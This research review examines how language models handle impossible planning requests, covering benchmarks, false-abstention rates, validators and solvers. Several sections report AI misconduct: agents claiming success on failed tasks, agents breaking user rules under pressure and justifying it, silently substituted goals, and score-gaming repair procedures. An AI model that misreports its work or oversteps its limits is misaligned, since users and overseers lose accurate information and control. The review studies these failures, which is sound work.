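To make a problem infeasible, the annotators changed one quantity, time window, capacity or rule until no valid plan remained. They preferred to make problems barely infeasible, as with the exam gate that closes at 8:30 or the request for 187 units when there are only 186. An impossible *TREK* budget is always at least 8% too low, so a rough estimate can be enough to reject it, but such an estimate would not reveal a shortage of one unit in 187.

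The labels depend on human checking. A second person solved each problem without seeing the answer, and then Claude Opus 5.5 did the same. When the results disagreed, people reviewed the problem and made the final decision. Human checking is weaker than a proof by a program, but it allowed Masud and colleagues to include many more kinds of conflict than the three in *TREK*.

The table shows the results in per cent. Only the two GPT models and the marked version of Qwen3.5-27B reasoned before answering.

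| Model | Detection | False plans | Unusable replies to infeasible problems | False abstention | Difference, in points | Correct plans for feasible problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 92.2 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking on | 90.2 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 88.2 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking off | 64.1 | 35.9 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 23.1 | 19.5 |
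| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.5 | 59.4 | 1.2 | 21.8 | 17.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.9 | 69.1 | 0.0 | 16.5 | 14.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.2 | 84.8 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| TigerLLM 12B | 4.7 | 78.5 | 16.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1 | 26.6 | 70.3 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3 | 92.6 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.8 | 76.6 | 22.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 4.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol missed one of the 256 infeasible problems. Its plan cost 61,800 taka, one taka over budget, but the model gave the total as 60,300 taka.

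Gemma 3 had a low rate of false plans only because most of its replies were unusable. About nine in ten of its usable replies to infeasible problems were false plans.

### The same model with thinking on and off

The two rows for Qwen3.5-27B are the cleanest comparison because both use the same weights. With thinking on, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This setting's detection rate was 90.2%, up from 64.1% with thinking off, and its false abstention rate was 2.0%, down from 41.0%. The difference between the two rates therefore rose from 23.1 points to 88.2.

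The model's "infeasible" answers were much more reliable with thinking on. With thinking off, it answered "infeasible" about 469 times and was right about 164 times (35%). With thinking on, it gave that answer about 246 times and was right about 231 times (94%). Its share of correct plans also roughly quadrupled.

Making the model larger helped much less. From Qwen3.5-2B to the 27B version with thinking off, the difference rose from 0.7 points to 23.1.

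The one comparable pair in *TREK* shows the opposite pattern. Kimi-K2-Thinking handled 87.3% of the impossible requests correctly, and Kimi-K2.5 handled 93.6%. *TREK* suggests that long reasoning can make an agent worse at following strict tool formats. But the two Kimi models are different versions, not one model with a setting changed, so the Qwen result is better evidence of what reasoning does, although it covers only one model.

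Masud and colleagues also found that models' planning accuracy dropped much more than their detection accuracy on harder problems, which have more constraints and relevant facts. GPT-6 Luna's share of correct plans fell from 96.0% on easy problems to 69.0% on hard ones. With thinking on, Qwen3.5-27B fell from 91.6% to 59.6% on plans, but only from 96.0% to 90.3% on detection.

The paper concludes that recognising infeasibility is less sensitive to difficulty than building a plan. This makes sense for problems with a single conflict, since extra constraints don't remove it. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-27B's detection rate rose from 54.0% on easy problems to 67.0% on hard ones, while its rate of correct plans fell from 37.2% to 7.4%. These figures are weaker support for the conclusion, because the model may have answered "infeasible" more often when a problem looked complicated. False-abstention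 rates for each level of difficulty would show whether it did, but the published breakdown doesn't include them.

### Learning to answer "infeasible" every time

On *BANGLAPLAN*, a program that always answers "infeasible" scores 25.6%, and seven of the 11 configurations scored lower. Masud and colleagues showed how easily a model can learn to give that answer every time. They trained Qwen3.5-2B on the correct answers to 834 problems and tested it on the other 166, of which 42 were infeasible.

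| Result on the 166 test problems (%) | Before training | After training | Always "infeasible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 2.4 | 27.1 | 25.3 |
| Detection rate | 0.0 | 95.2 | 100.0 |
| False-abstention rate | 0.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| Correct plans for feasible problems | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

The 95.2% detection rate means little, because the trained model answered "infeasible" to 151 of the 166 problems. Its detection rate is 5.7 points higher than its false-abstention rate, with a 95% margin of error of about 8 points, so the model may have learned nothing about which problems are infeasible. The number of correct plans rose from four to five.

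Masud and colleagues suggest that the form of the answers explains this. All infeasible problems have the same short answer, while each feasible one has its own long answer, so the short answer is much easier to learn. They caution that they tested only one small model and one training method.

### Football tickets and household tasks

Some benchmarks include impossible requests without asking the model to judge whether each request is possible. *Ticket-Bench* (Almeida, Laitz and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that buy football tickets in a simulated shop. A customer might want the cheapest weekday match in a given city. The 1,020 requests are in six languages, and for 15% of them no match meets the conditions.

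The scoring program checks only which tickets the agent has bought by the end. An agent passes an impossible request by buying nothing, whether it explains the problem to the customer, gives up or gets confused. But an agent that fails has spent the customer's money on a ticket that doesn't fit the request.

Each model attempted every request three times. A request's score is the share of successful attempts, cubed, so two successes out of three give (2/3)³, or about 0.30. GPT-5 did best with an average of 0.91, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.70. Almeida and colleagues give overall scores but don't report the impossible requests separately in their main results.

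The overall scores show that at least four of the 25 models bought tickets for some requests that no match could satisfy. An agent that never bought anything would score 0.15, because it would be right about every impossible request, and these four models scored less than that. The lowest scorer, xLAM-2-3b at 0.06, must have bought tickets in at least about a quarter of its attempts at impossible requests. GPT-5's overall score is less informative, because its score on impossible requests could be anywhere from about 0.40, if all its errors were on them, to 1.

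Conflicts can also be physical. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) pairs 258 Persian instructions with photographs of homes and offices. Thirteen of the instructions are infeasible, such as one to put a laptop in a bag that is too small for it. The model has to judge the sizes from the photograph because the text gives no measurements.

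Pourasghari and colleagues examined the 12 lowest-scoring test outputs of their best system, which ran on the open model Gemma-3-27B. In three cases, the system planned an infeasible task. In two others, it rejected a feasible one, once after asking which of two objects the user meant and getting no useful answer from the simulated user. Only five of the 99 test instructions are infeasible, so the system missed at least three of the five. Five instructions are too few to give a reliable rate, and only one person labelled each instruction. The result still suggests that a model may have more trouble with a conflict it has to see than with one stated in numbers.

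### Which models rarely flag impossible problems

The claim that language models rarely flag impossible problems still holds for small models that answer without reasoning. In *BANGLAPLAN*, Llama 3.1 8B, TigerLLM, both Gemma models and Qwen3.5-2B detected at most 6.2% of the infeasible problems. It also holds for the older models that recognised 8.9% of the unsolvable cases in the October 2026 classical planning study and, less strongly, for o1-preview, which detected 27% in 2024.

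The strongest models now recognize most everyday requests that no plan can satisfy. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.5-27B with thinking on all detected at least 90% of the infeasible problems in *BANGLAPLAN* while rejecting fewer than 3% of the feasible ones. In *TREK*, 13 of the 15 models refused more than half of the impossible requests for the right reason, and four of them refused at least 91%. Both tests offer "infeasible" as an answer, and detection could be lower without that option.

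Qwen3.5-27B with thinking off often flags impossible requests, but it also rejects two in five of the requests it could have planned.

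## When an invalid plan amounts to a claim that it works

*TREK* makes agents state whether a trip is feasible, but most planning benchmarks collect only the plan. If an itinerary goes over budget, the model may have misled the traveller, added up the prices wrongly or pointed out the problem. These cases usually get the same score, although only some involve a false claim that the plan works.

### Four ways to hand over the same trip

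The invented trip for three travellers costs $1,995, but their budget is $1,400. A validator would reject the plan whatever the model wrote around it. The table shows four possible replies with the same bookings.

| Version | What the travellers read | What the model's reasoning contains |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | The itinerary, without a total | No total |
| Assurance | The itinerary and "Total: $765, within your budget" | The cost for one traveller, mistaken for the total |
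| Noticed violation | The itinerary, without a total | "$1,995 is too much, but they want a full plan" |
| Warning | The itinerary and "This costs $1,995, which is $595 over your budget" | The correct total |

The travellers would read the same reply whether the model never added up the cost or detected the overrun and didn't report it. Only the model's reasoning could show which happened, and it is imperfect evidence. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a written rationale may not reflect the computation behind an answer, and they base all their measures on plans and actions.

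A model can also combine these versions. The worst combination would be to calculate $1,995 and then write "within your budget".

Real outputs resemble several of them. The TravelPlanner agent that planned the San Diego trip detected the overrun and delivered the plan anyway. GPT-6.1 Sol came close to giving a false assurance on *BANGLAPLAN* by understating the cost of an over-budget plan.

In *HEAL*, Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models household tasks for a simulated robot, and some of the simulated homes lacked the objects needed for the task. They found that models substituted other goals, sometimes silently and sometimes openly. When asked to turn on a washing machine that wasn't there, one model set the goal of turning on the shower without mentioning that the machine was missing. When asked to pick up a cat, another replied that there was no cat and that the goal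 couldn't be fulfilled, and then set the goal of picking up a pair of trousers.

### From a broken limit to a false claim

The argument that an invalid plan misrepresents itself has five premises:

1. The user asked for a plan that meets stated limits.
2. The model returned a plan without reservation.
3. Returning a plan without reservation implies that it meets the limits.
4. The plan doesn't meet them.
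5. The model could have said so.

If all five premises hold, the model told the user something false and could have avoided doing so. Benchmarks mostly measure premise 4, so the others need separate support.

Premise 1 holds for the budget in every TravelPlanner request, but not for every rule in the scoring script. Some prompts did not include the ban on repeating a restaurant. A plan that breaks only that rule fails the test, but giving it to a traveller who never asked for variety does not amount to a false claim.

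Premise 2 is hard to check from published scores. TravelPlanner agents write free text, which GPT-4-Turbo converts into a structured form before the script checks it, as *TREK* points out. The script checks bookings and costs, so a sentence warning that the trip is over budget can't change the result. The published results therefore don't show how many of the invalid plans came with a warning. To find out, someone would have to read the original replies or score the warnings separately.

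Premise 3 depends on how people normally understand an answer. A traveller who asks for a trip under $1,400 and gets an itinerary without comment will reasonably assume that it costs less than $1,400. Philosophers of language call this a conversational implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without stating it. A speaker can cancel an implicature, for example by adding "this is $595 over your budget". The version with a warning therefore doesn't imply that the trip is within budget. Premise 3 isn't needed for the version with an assurance, because the claim is explicit there.

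The implication that a plan works is weaker if the user asked for a rough draft or knows that a validator will check the plan before anyone books. It is stronger if the model could have answered "no solution" but returned a plan instead. Some tests avoid this ambiguity by defining what the output means. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define an online agent's final "submit" call as a claim that it has reached the goal, and *TREK*'s form has a field for feasibility.

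Under such a definition, many failures are not claims of success. Most of the online agents that missed an infeasibility tried an impossible action, which ended the attempt before they could submit anything, so they never claimed to have succeeded.

Premise 4 depends on the validator, and it fails only if the validator is wrong. *TripScore*'s faulty rule for overnight trains, for example, would make a true statement about a valid plan look false.

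Premise 5 combines two conditions, that the model was free to report the problem and that it had detected it. A model that arrives at $765 because it forgot to count two of the travellers has not detected the overrun. Its assurance is false, but the error is honest, like a travel agent's mistake in addition. If the prompt contained all the prices, one could still criticise the model for not checking.

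The first four premises are therefore enough to call the plan a false claim. Calling it deceptive also requires evidence that the model detected the violation and withheld that information. The travellers are $595 short whether the plan is an honest mistake or a deception, but better arithmetic would fix only the mistake.

Sometimes the software around the model has a record that the plan failed. When HiMAP-Travel falls back on its best failed attempt, the program has recorded the failure before the traveller sees the plan, so the developer could add a warning without changing the model.

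### What models report about their own success

Assurances are the easiest of the four versions to study because researchers can compare a model's statements with a program's results. *From Language to Action* (2026) does this for language models that control a simulated robot. An agent ends a task by calling an "End-Task" tool, and the study then compares the agent's own assessment of whether the task is complete with the simulator's result.

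Every model that failed at least once also reported success in some of its failed trials. DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in all its trials. Claude succeeded in every trial, so the experiment doesn't show how it would report a failure.

These agents had acted in a simulated world before they judged the result. A model that writes an itinerary in one go gets no feedback from its bookings, so it has less basis for saying the plan works. The robot results show that a model's statement of success is poor evidence of success, but because of this difference they don't measure how often models wrongly present travel plans as workable.

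*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) describes a validator that records false reports separately from other mistakes. The validator assigns the code "fabricated" when an agent reports values or a successful change although no tool call ran, or when it claims a change that never succeeded. Refusals, incomplete work, wrong parameters and wrong final states have their own codes. The validator assigns the first code that fits and checks for "fabricated" before these others, so a run with both a false report and a wrong parameter counts as a false report.

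The researchers also compared the validator with three human annotators, who judged 85 runs against the task descriptions. The validator and the annotators disagreed on 18 runs. The researchers replayed the tool calls to see what had happened, and the results supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none, with two cases ambiguous. Evidently, people can read a plausible account of a run and miss that it doesn't match the log.

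A planning benchmark could use the same method. A program already computes the real cost of each itinerary, so the benchmark would only have to extract any total or assurance from the reply and check it against that cost. The reply in which GPT-6.1 Sol understated the cost would then count as giving a false total as well as a failed plan.

### Agents that notice a broken rule and carry on

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, looked for violations that agents notice and then justify. In a preliminary study, they added five constraints to TravelPlanner, such as a minimum hotel rating and a rule that the user must confirm costly actions. One variant extended the runs to more than fifty steps, and another added random tool errors. Both lowered the pass rates, although nobody urged the agents to break a rule. Pass rates fell more for requirements stated by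 the user than for commonsense rules.

The main experiment used 1,000 tasks adapted from TravelPlanner, two benchmarks of web and tool use, and a set of 50 medical scenarios. Jiang and Tang made the goal conflict with a rule, for example by banning flights when only a flight could meet the deadline, and created low-pressure and high-pressure versions. In some tasks no valid plan existed, so the right response was a justified refusal.

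They measured three things:

- **Adherence** is the share of applicable constraints that the agent satisfies, averaged over the steps of a run.
- **Goal success** is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the goal, even by breaking a rule, or correctly refuses an impossible task.
- **The rationalization score** runs from 0 to 5. A principled refusal gets 0, a violation through confusion or forgetting gets 2, and a violation that the agent justifies as necessary gets 5.

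The table shows the results for agents without extra safeguards. The first two measures are percentages, under low and then high pressure.

| Model | Adherence | Goal success | Rationalization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6 → 32.2 | 13.1 → 9.2 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8 → 32.8 | 12.2 → 11.6 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1 → 39.7 | 48.1 → 50.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 → 46.8 | 66.3 → 58.5 | 4.4 |
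| GPT-4o | 71.1 → 54.5 | 60.9 → 69.0 | 4.6 |

Every model followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents deliberately break rules to reach their goals. GPT-4o fits that description best because its goal success rose as its adherence fell. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell the most, but it also reached its goals less often.

The claim that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline has less support. In relative terms, GPT-4o lost 23% of its adherence and the much smaller Qwen3-8B lost 24%. The rationalization score, however, does rise steadily down the table. Scores are whole numbers, so GPT-4o's average of 4.6 means that at least four in five of its scored runs received a 4 or a 5. These are the scores for violations that the agent recognises and defends to some degree.

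GPT-4o also assigned those scores, including for its own runs. To check its scoring, three people scored 300 runs, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority 92.3% of the time. The scores are therefore fairly credible as descriptions of the written reasoning, though written reasoning may not reflect a model's computation.

Some simple safeguards didn't prevent the decline. When GPT-4o had to criticise its own plan before acting, its adherence still fell from 70.9% to 52.9%, and its rationalization score rose to 4.8. Hiding the user's urgency and raw error messages from the planning model helped more, at least for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose adherence fell by 12.5 points instead of 22.4.

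In one TravelPlanner case, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9:00 without flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request expressed no urgency, the agent apologised and said that no permitted route was available. When it did, the agent ran the same searches, noted that the strict policy would lead to failure, and decided to book a flight "as an exception".

This agent clearly noticed the violation, but the published account of the urgent case doesn't show whether it misled anyone, because the account ends with the agent's reasoning. If the agent then told the traveller that it had booked a flight against the rule, it broke the rule openly. If it simply delivered the itinerary, it withheld something it knew. The rationalization score doesn't distinguish these cases either, because the judge sees the request, the rules and the reasoning, but not the final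 reply.

The main results also pool all four task sources, so they give no separate rate for travel plans. *Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, reports identical figures and therefore isn't an independent replication. It adds a mathematical model in which an agent breaks a rule once the pressure to succeed outweighs the penalty. Jiang and colleagues describe the equations as conceptual and not meant for calculating numbers, so the model restates the explanation without testing it.

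### When the instructions leave no room for "impossible"

A model may recognise a conflict but have no permitted way to report it, as when TravelPlanner and the scheduling benchmarks instruct it to return only a plan. Returning a plan is then weaker evidence of misrepresentation, because the model was following instructions about the form of its answer.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues always allowed models to answer "unsolvable", but the models rarely did so when it was correct, so the required answer format can't explain those misses.

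Some models also refuse when the expected output is a plan or a goal. In the household tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes replied that it couldn't turn on a light because the scene contained no information about one. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the other models returned an empty set of goals at best. In the harder of the two simulated environments, when all the objects needed for the task were missing, Gemini 2.0 Flash still included them in 20% of the checks, compared with 61% for GPT-4o.

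Comparing benchmarks can't show how much the allowed answers affect results, because benchmarks also differ in their tasks and models. A fair test would give one model the same problems twice, once with "infeasible" as an allowed answer and once without. It would also need solvable problems, because offering that answer suggests that some problems may be impossible and could lead the model to call more solvable problems infeasible.

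### The river-crossing dispute

A benchmark can also require a plan for an impossible problem by accident. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely discussed study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four types of puzzle and reported that the models' accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain difficulty. In one type, several actors and their agents have to cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people in puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs, and three in larger puzzles.

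Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles in which a boat for three must carry six or more pairs across a river, and counted the models' answers as failures although the puzzles have no solution. Lawsen (2025) objected to this in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short reply written largely by the model Claude Opus.

The objection about solvability is right. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) gives the limits. The puzzle has a solution only for up to three pairs if the boat holds two people, and only for up to five if it holds three. If the boat holds four, any number of pairs can cross. Two pairs row over, one pair brings the boat back, and they repeat this until everyone is across, so nobody is ever separated from their own agent.

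Lawsen also says that models got zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable, but the reply includes no model outputs for these puzzles to support this. The prompt from Shojaee and colleagues asked how the group should cross and required a list of boat moves without comments, so a model couldn't answer that the crossing was impossible without breaking the required format.

In the revised Apple paper, Shojaee and colleagues say they filtered the samples to keep those in the requested format, including the sequence of moves. They might therefore have excluded a reply that only explained why the puzzle was impossible, instead of scoring it zero, which further complicates Lawsen's claim. The models' original replies to the puzzles with six or more pairs would show whether they recognised that the puzzles were impossible, tried to solve them or did both.

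In an appendix, Shojaee and colleagues respond that puzzles with six or more pairs are less suitable for testing planning, because the best boat size becomes four, which changes the puzzle's structure. They now limit their analysis to fewer than six pairs, without saying plainly that the larger puzzles had no solution. They also argue that their main finding still holds, because most of the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes 11 moves.

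That defence works for the models they tested, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, but it doesn't extend to all reasoning models of that year. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on each of a range of solvable puzzles. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, and struggled most with four and five pairs and a boat for three. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but the simple back-and-forth method does that in 197 crossings, so success there takes persistence more than search. The replication left out impossible puzzles, so it can't show whether Gemini would have recognised one.

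Lawsen's reply also includes an example of a warning that an automatic checker would not record. In Tower of Hanoi, another of the puzzles, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, and the number of moves needed roughly doubles with each extra disc. In someone else's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. The checker would record an incomplete solution, just as it would if the model had stopped without comment.

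Such warnings don't account for most of the failures on that puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues report that models typically made their first wrong move after about 40 of the 255 moves needed for eight discs, long before the length of the answer should have forced them to stop. A full list with an illegal fortieth move is an invalid plan that looks complete, unlike an answer that the model openly says it is cutting short.

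## Why models return a plan anyway, and what makes them report the conflict

Suppose a traveller has $500 for a two-night trip, the cheapest return flight costs $320, and the cheapest room costs $110 a night. The trip costs at least $320 + 2 × $110 = $540, so no plan fits the budget. If a model returns an itinerary anyway, there are four plausible explanations.

| Explanation | What happens with the $500 trip | Remedy |
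|---|---|---|
| Too little search | The model tries a few combinations and never establishes that all of them cost too much | A solver that covers every combination |
| Constraints handled singly | The model compares $320 with $500, then $220 with $500, and both fit | A list of all the limits and a check of the whole plan |
| Unreliable self-checking | The model adds up the costs wrongly and approves the plan | An external validator |
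| Rewards for answering | The model gets $540 and returns the itinerary anyway | Training and grading that give credit for "no solution" |

The traveller may get the same reply in all four cases, so only experiments that change one thing at a time can tell the explanations apart. Most existing experiments change several things at once.

### Too little search

Ruling out every itinerary can take far more work than finding one that fits. With 50 flights and 80 hotels there are 4,000 combinations, and a model that rules out ten of them still has 3,990 left to check.

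The best experimental support comes from Qwen3.5-27B, which distinguished infeasible errands from feasible ones far better with thinking on. But longer reasoning also lets a model add up costs and check a draft, so the comparison doesn't show that search caused the improvement. The $500 trip hardly needs a search, because the cheapest flight and the cheapest room together exceed the budget, which rules out all 4,000 combinations at once.

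Too little search also doesn't explain why models return a plan. A model that fails to find one could just as well declare the problem infeasible, as GPT-5.2 often did in *Infeasibility Aware Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The main task was to fit a network of variables onto a quantum chip whose qubits (its basic units) connect only to a few neighbours. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 recognised every infeasible case but also rejected 45% of the solvable ones.

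Longer reasoning does harm on some other kinds of unanswerable question. *AbstentionBench* compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have. Allowing more reasoning generally improved their answers but made them abstain even less. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain no planning tasks, and many of the questions lack a fact that the answer depends on. A model can't calculate a missing fact, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to invent one. The $500 trip includes all the prices, so more calculation should help the model find the conflict. This may be why reasoning helped on *BANGLAPLAN* and hurt on *AbstentionBench*, but that is an inference, because the two benchmarks also tested different models.

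### Constraints that fit one at a time

In tests by Choi and colleagues, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent passed 80.3% of TravelPlanner's commonsense checks, but only 29.6% of its plans passed all eight. If the failures were independent, even fewer plans would have passed all eight, at most 0.803^8, or about 17%. The gap between the individual and joint pass rates is therefore no evidence that models lose track of constraints in combination.

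A more informative experiment tested ATLAS, Choi and colleagues' own system, with and without the agent that lists all the constraints before planning starts. Without this agent, the share of plans that met every stated constraint fell by 14.4 percentage points. A written list evidently helps, but it would also help a model that had overlooked a requirement.

The classical planning tests also support this explanation, since models detected the robot that couldn't pick up a ball far more often than conflicts such as the loop of blocks. But those tasks also differ in other ways, so the explanation still rests mostly on inference.

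A direct test would offer the traveller with a $500 budget either a package for $540 or a flight and two nights priced separately that add up to the same total. A model that rejects the package but accepts the separate bookings must have trouble combining the prices.

### Checks that miss the error

Experiments on self-checking give mixed results. In *Constraint-aware path planning from natural language instructions using large language models*, Shim and Wei (2026) had GPT-4-Turbo plan routes through a set of cities. With a verification step, 95.4% of the routes from 800 runs were valid, compared with 85.6% without it, so verification removed about two thirds of the invalid routes.

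That gain didn't come from self-critique alone. For three of the four problem types, the system had a prepared template whose constraints it could express as inequalities and check mathematically. The model had to check its route against its own statement of the rules only for unfamiliar problems. Shim and Wei don't report the two kinds of checking separately.

They found that detecting an error and correcting it are separate abilities. With more than about 15 to 20 cities, the model often skipped cities or visited them twice. The verification step still caught these errors, but the model couldn't reliably fix them.

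Models did worse on *NATURAL PLAN*'s trip-planning tasks when asked to correct their own plans, and a second model call that reviewed each action didn't help the older classical planning agents recognise a single unsolvable task. GPT-5, however, sorted valid from invalid PlanBench plans almost perfectly. Unreliable checking is therefore a good explanation for older models' invalid plans, but a recent model that delivers a short invalid plan may be able to check it and not do so before answering.

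### Training and grading that reward an answer

A model can also find the conflict and still return a plan. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models, like students facing hard exam questions, guess because training and grading reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than "I don't know". Both arguments are about language models in general, so applying them to itineraries is an inference.

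The incentive is easy to calculate for a planning benchmark with only solvable tasks. Suppose a valid plan earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and an invalid plan costs *c* points. If the model's plan is valid with probability *v*, submitting it earns on average

*v* − *c*(1 − *v*)

This is above zero when *v* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). TravelPlanner has no penalty, so *c* is 0 and the model should submit a plan even if it has only a 1% chance of being valid. With a penalty of one point, the model should submit a plan only if it is more than 50% likely to be valid, and with a penalty of three points, only if it is more than 75% likely.

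Grading can also reward models for abstaining too often. In *BANGLAPLAN*, 25.6% of the problems are infeasible, so a model that always answers "infeasible" scores 25.6%. A model that always submits a plan has to solve more than 34% of the feasible problems (0.256/0.744) to beat that score. Giving credit for "infeasible" therefore works only if models lose credit for giving that answer to feasible problems. Kalai and colleagues want the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards to change their scoring, because they doubt that additional hallucination tests would outweigh the existing incentive.

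*AbstentionBench* provides experimental evidence that training affects abstention. It compared versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The final stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify as correct, reduced abstention. This ties the effect to a particular type of reward, though the evidence again comes from questions rather than plans.

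Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for signs that models recognise a flaw in a problem and answer anyway. They gave five open reasoning models flawed maths problems, such as ones missing a key fact, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Abstention rates ranged from 16.9% for the weakest model to 54.2% for the strongest. In the other cases, the models either filled in the missing information or kept reasoning until they reached the length limit.

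The researchers then interrupted the reasoning at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the runs that had reached the length limit, the model correctly abstained at one of these points. This is suggestive, but each interruption gave the model another chance to say "I don't know" by luck. The models could often explain the flaw too, but the researchers had asked them why the question was unanswerable, which revealed that it was.

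The models' internal activity provides stronger evidence. By the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier trained on this activity could usually tell answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy. Liu and colleagues used this signal to decide when to nudge a model towards abstaining. The strongest model's abstention rate rose from 54.2% to 78.2%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%. These models evidently had usable information about the flaw that they didn't act on. Whether the same is true of travel budgets is unknown, but the agent that planned the San Diego trip calculated the overrun and delivered the plan anyway.

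Scoring can shape how a planning system behaves. *SBCO* (Kulkarni, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that automatically writes checking programs and repair procedures for an agent, and keeps the changes that raise its benchmark score. The score for shopping tasks didn't penalise unnecessary items, and the resulting procedure added missing products to the cart but never removed wrong ones.

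### A validator that sends plans back

The simplest remedy leaves the model as it is and puts a validator between it and the user. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) argue for this division of labour in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. The basic loop has four steps:

1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. The validator checks it against every constraint.
3. If the plan fails, the model receives a list of the violations and revises it.
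4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the permitted number of attempts runs out.

For the $500 trip, the validator would reject a $540 itinerary, then perhaps a $565 one, and so on until the attempts run out. If the validator is correct and complete, and the system withholds its failed attempts, which HiMAP-Travel does not, no invalid plan reaches the traveller.

The loop keeps the model from presenting unworkable plans, but it can't prove that a request is impossible. After ten rejected plans, the model can accurately report only "I found no trip within your budget", because an eleventh might have worked.

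### A solver that proves the conflict

Proving that no plan works takes a solver, and the language model's job changes from planning to translating. For the $500 trip, it writes down the flight price *f* and the nightly room price *h* as variables, along with the conditions:

- *f* ≥ 320
- *h* ≥ 110
- *f* + 2*h* ≤ 500

The first two conditions force *f* + 2*h* to be at least 540, which contradicts the third. A solver derives this without listing the itineraries and returns "unsatisfiable".

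Many solvers can also identify a set of conflicting constraints. Suppose the traveller also wants to visit a free museum. The system can drop one requirement at a time and run the solver again. Without the museum, the trip is still impossible, so the museum isn't part of the conflict. Dropping any one of the budget, the flight or the two nights makes the rest possible. These three form a minimal conflict, meaning that they can't all be met together but any two can.

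A traveller will usually want to adjust a requirement instead of dropping it, and the solver can test the options.

| Change | Lowest cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the museum | $540 | Still impossible |
| Raise the budget to $520 | $540 | Still impossible |
| Raise the budget to $540 | $540 | Possible, with nothing left over |
| Stay one night | $430 | Possible, with $70 left over |

The language model can then turn the result into a reply such as "No trip fits your $500 budget. The cheapest flight is $320 and two nights cost at least $220, so the minimum is $540. You could add $40, or stay one night for a total of $430." The reply should also name the dates and the sources searched, because a cheaper room elsewhere would change the answer. If the budget has to cover meals too, an extra $40 won't be enough.

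A request can contain more than one minimal conflict. If the traveller also has to arrive by 9:00 and the first flight lands at 10:00, a bigger budget won't make the trip possible. The system therefore has to run the solver again after each change before presenting the new trip as workable.

Hao and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to travel planning in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*. Choi and colleagues point out that such a system relies on all the constraints being known in advance, whereas a real agent discovers some, such as a hotel's minimum stay, while searching.

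Solvers can also run out of time. When a language model wrote the solver code for the quantum chip problems, the commercial solver Gurobi proved infeasibility within a minute in only 17.2% of the infeasible cases. A timeout, like ten rejected plans, doesn't establish whether a feasible plan exists.

### A checker with three verdicts

ATLAS addresses a problem that neither a validator nor a solver can fix, which is that the agent may not have found enough options. It works as follows:

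1. A search agent collects flights, hotels and restaurants.
2. A second agent lists the stated and unstated constraints.
3. A planner proposes an itinerary.
4. A checker returns "valid", "invalid" or "unsat" (short for unsatisfiable).
5. After "invalid", the planner revises the itinerary. After "unsat", another agent works out what information is missing and starts a new search.

In one example, no lodging in the chosen cities both offered a private room and accepted children under 10, so the system looked for lodging in another city.

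The table shows the final pass rates on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model.

| Version | Final pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One search, no checking | 20.6 |
| One round of checking | 29.4 |
| Three rounds of checking | 31.1 |
| Three rounds of checking and up to five new searches | 44.4 |

Checking added little after the third round, but new searches added 13 points. Many of the failures that remained after checking therefore occurred because the planner didn't have the right options to choose from, not because of arithmetic errors or reluctance to abstain.

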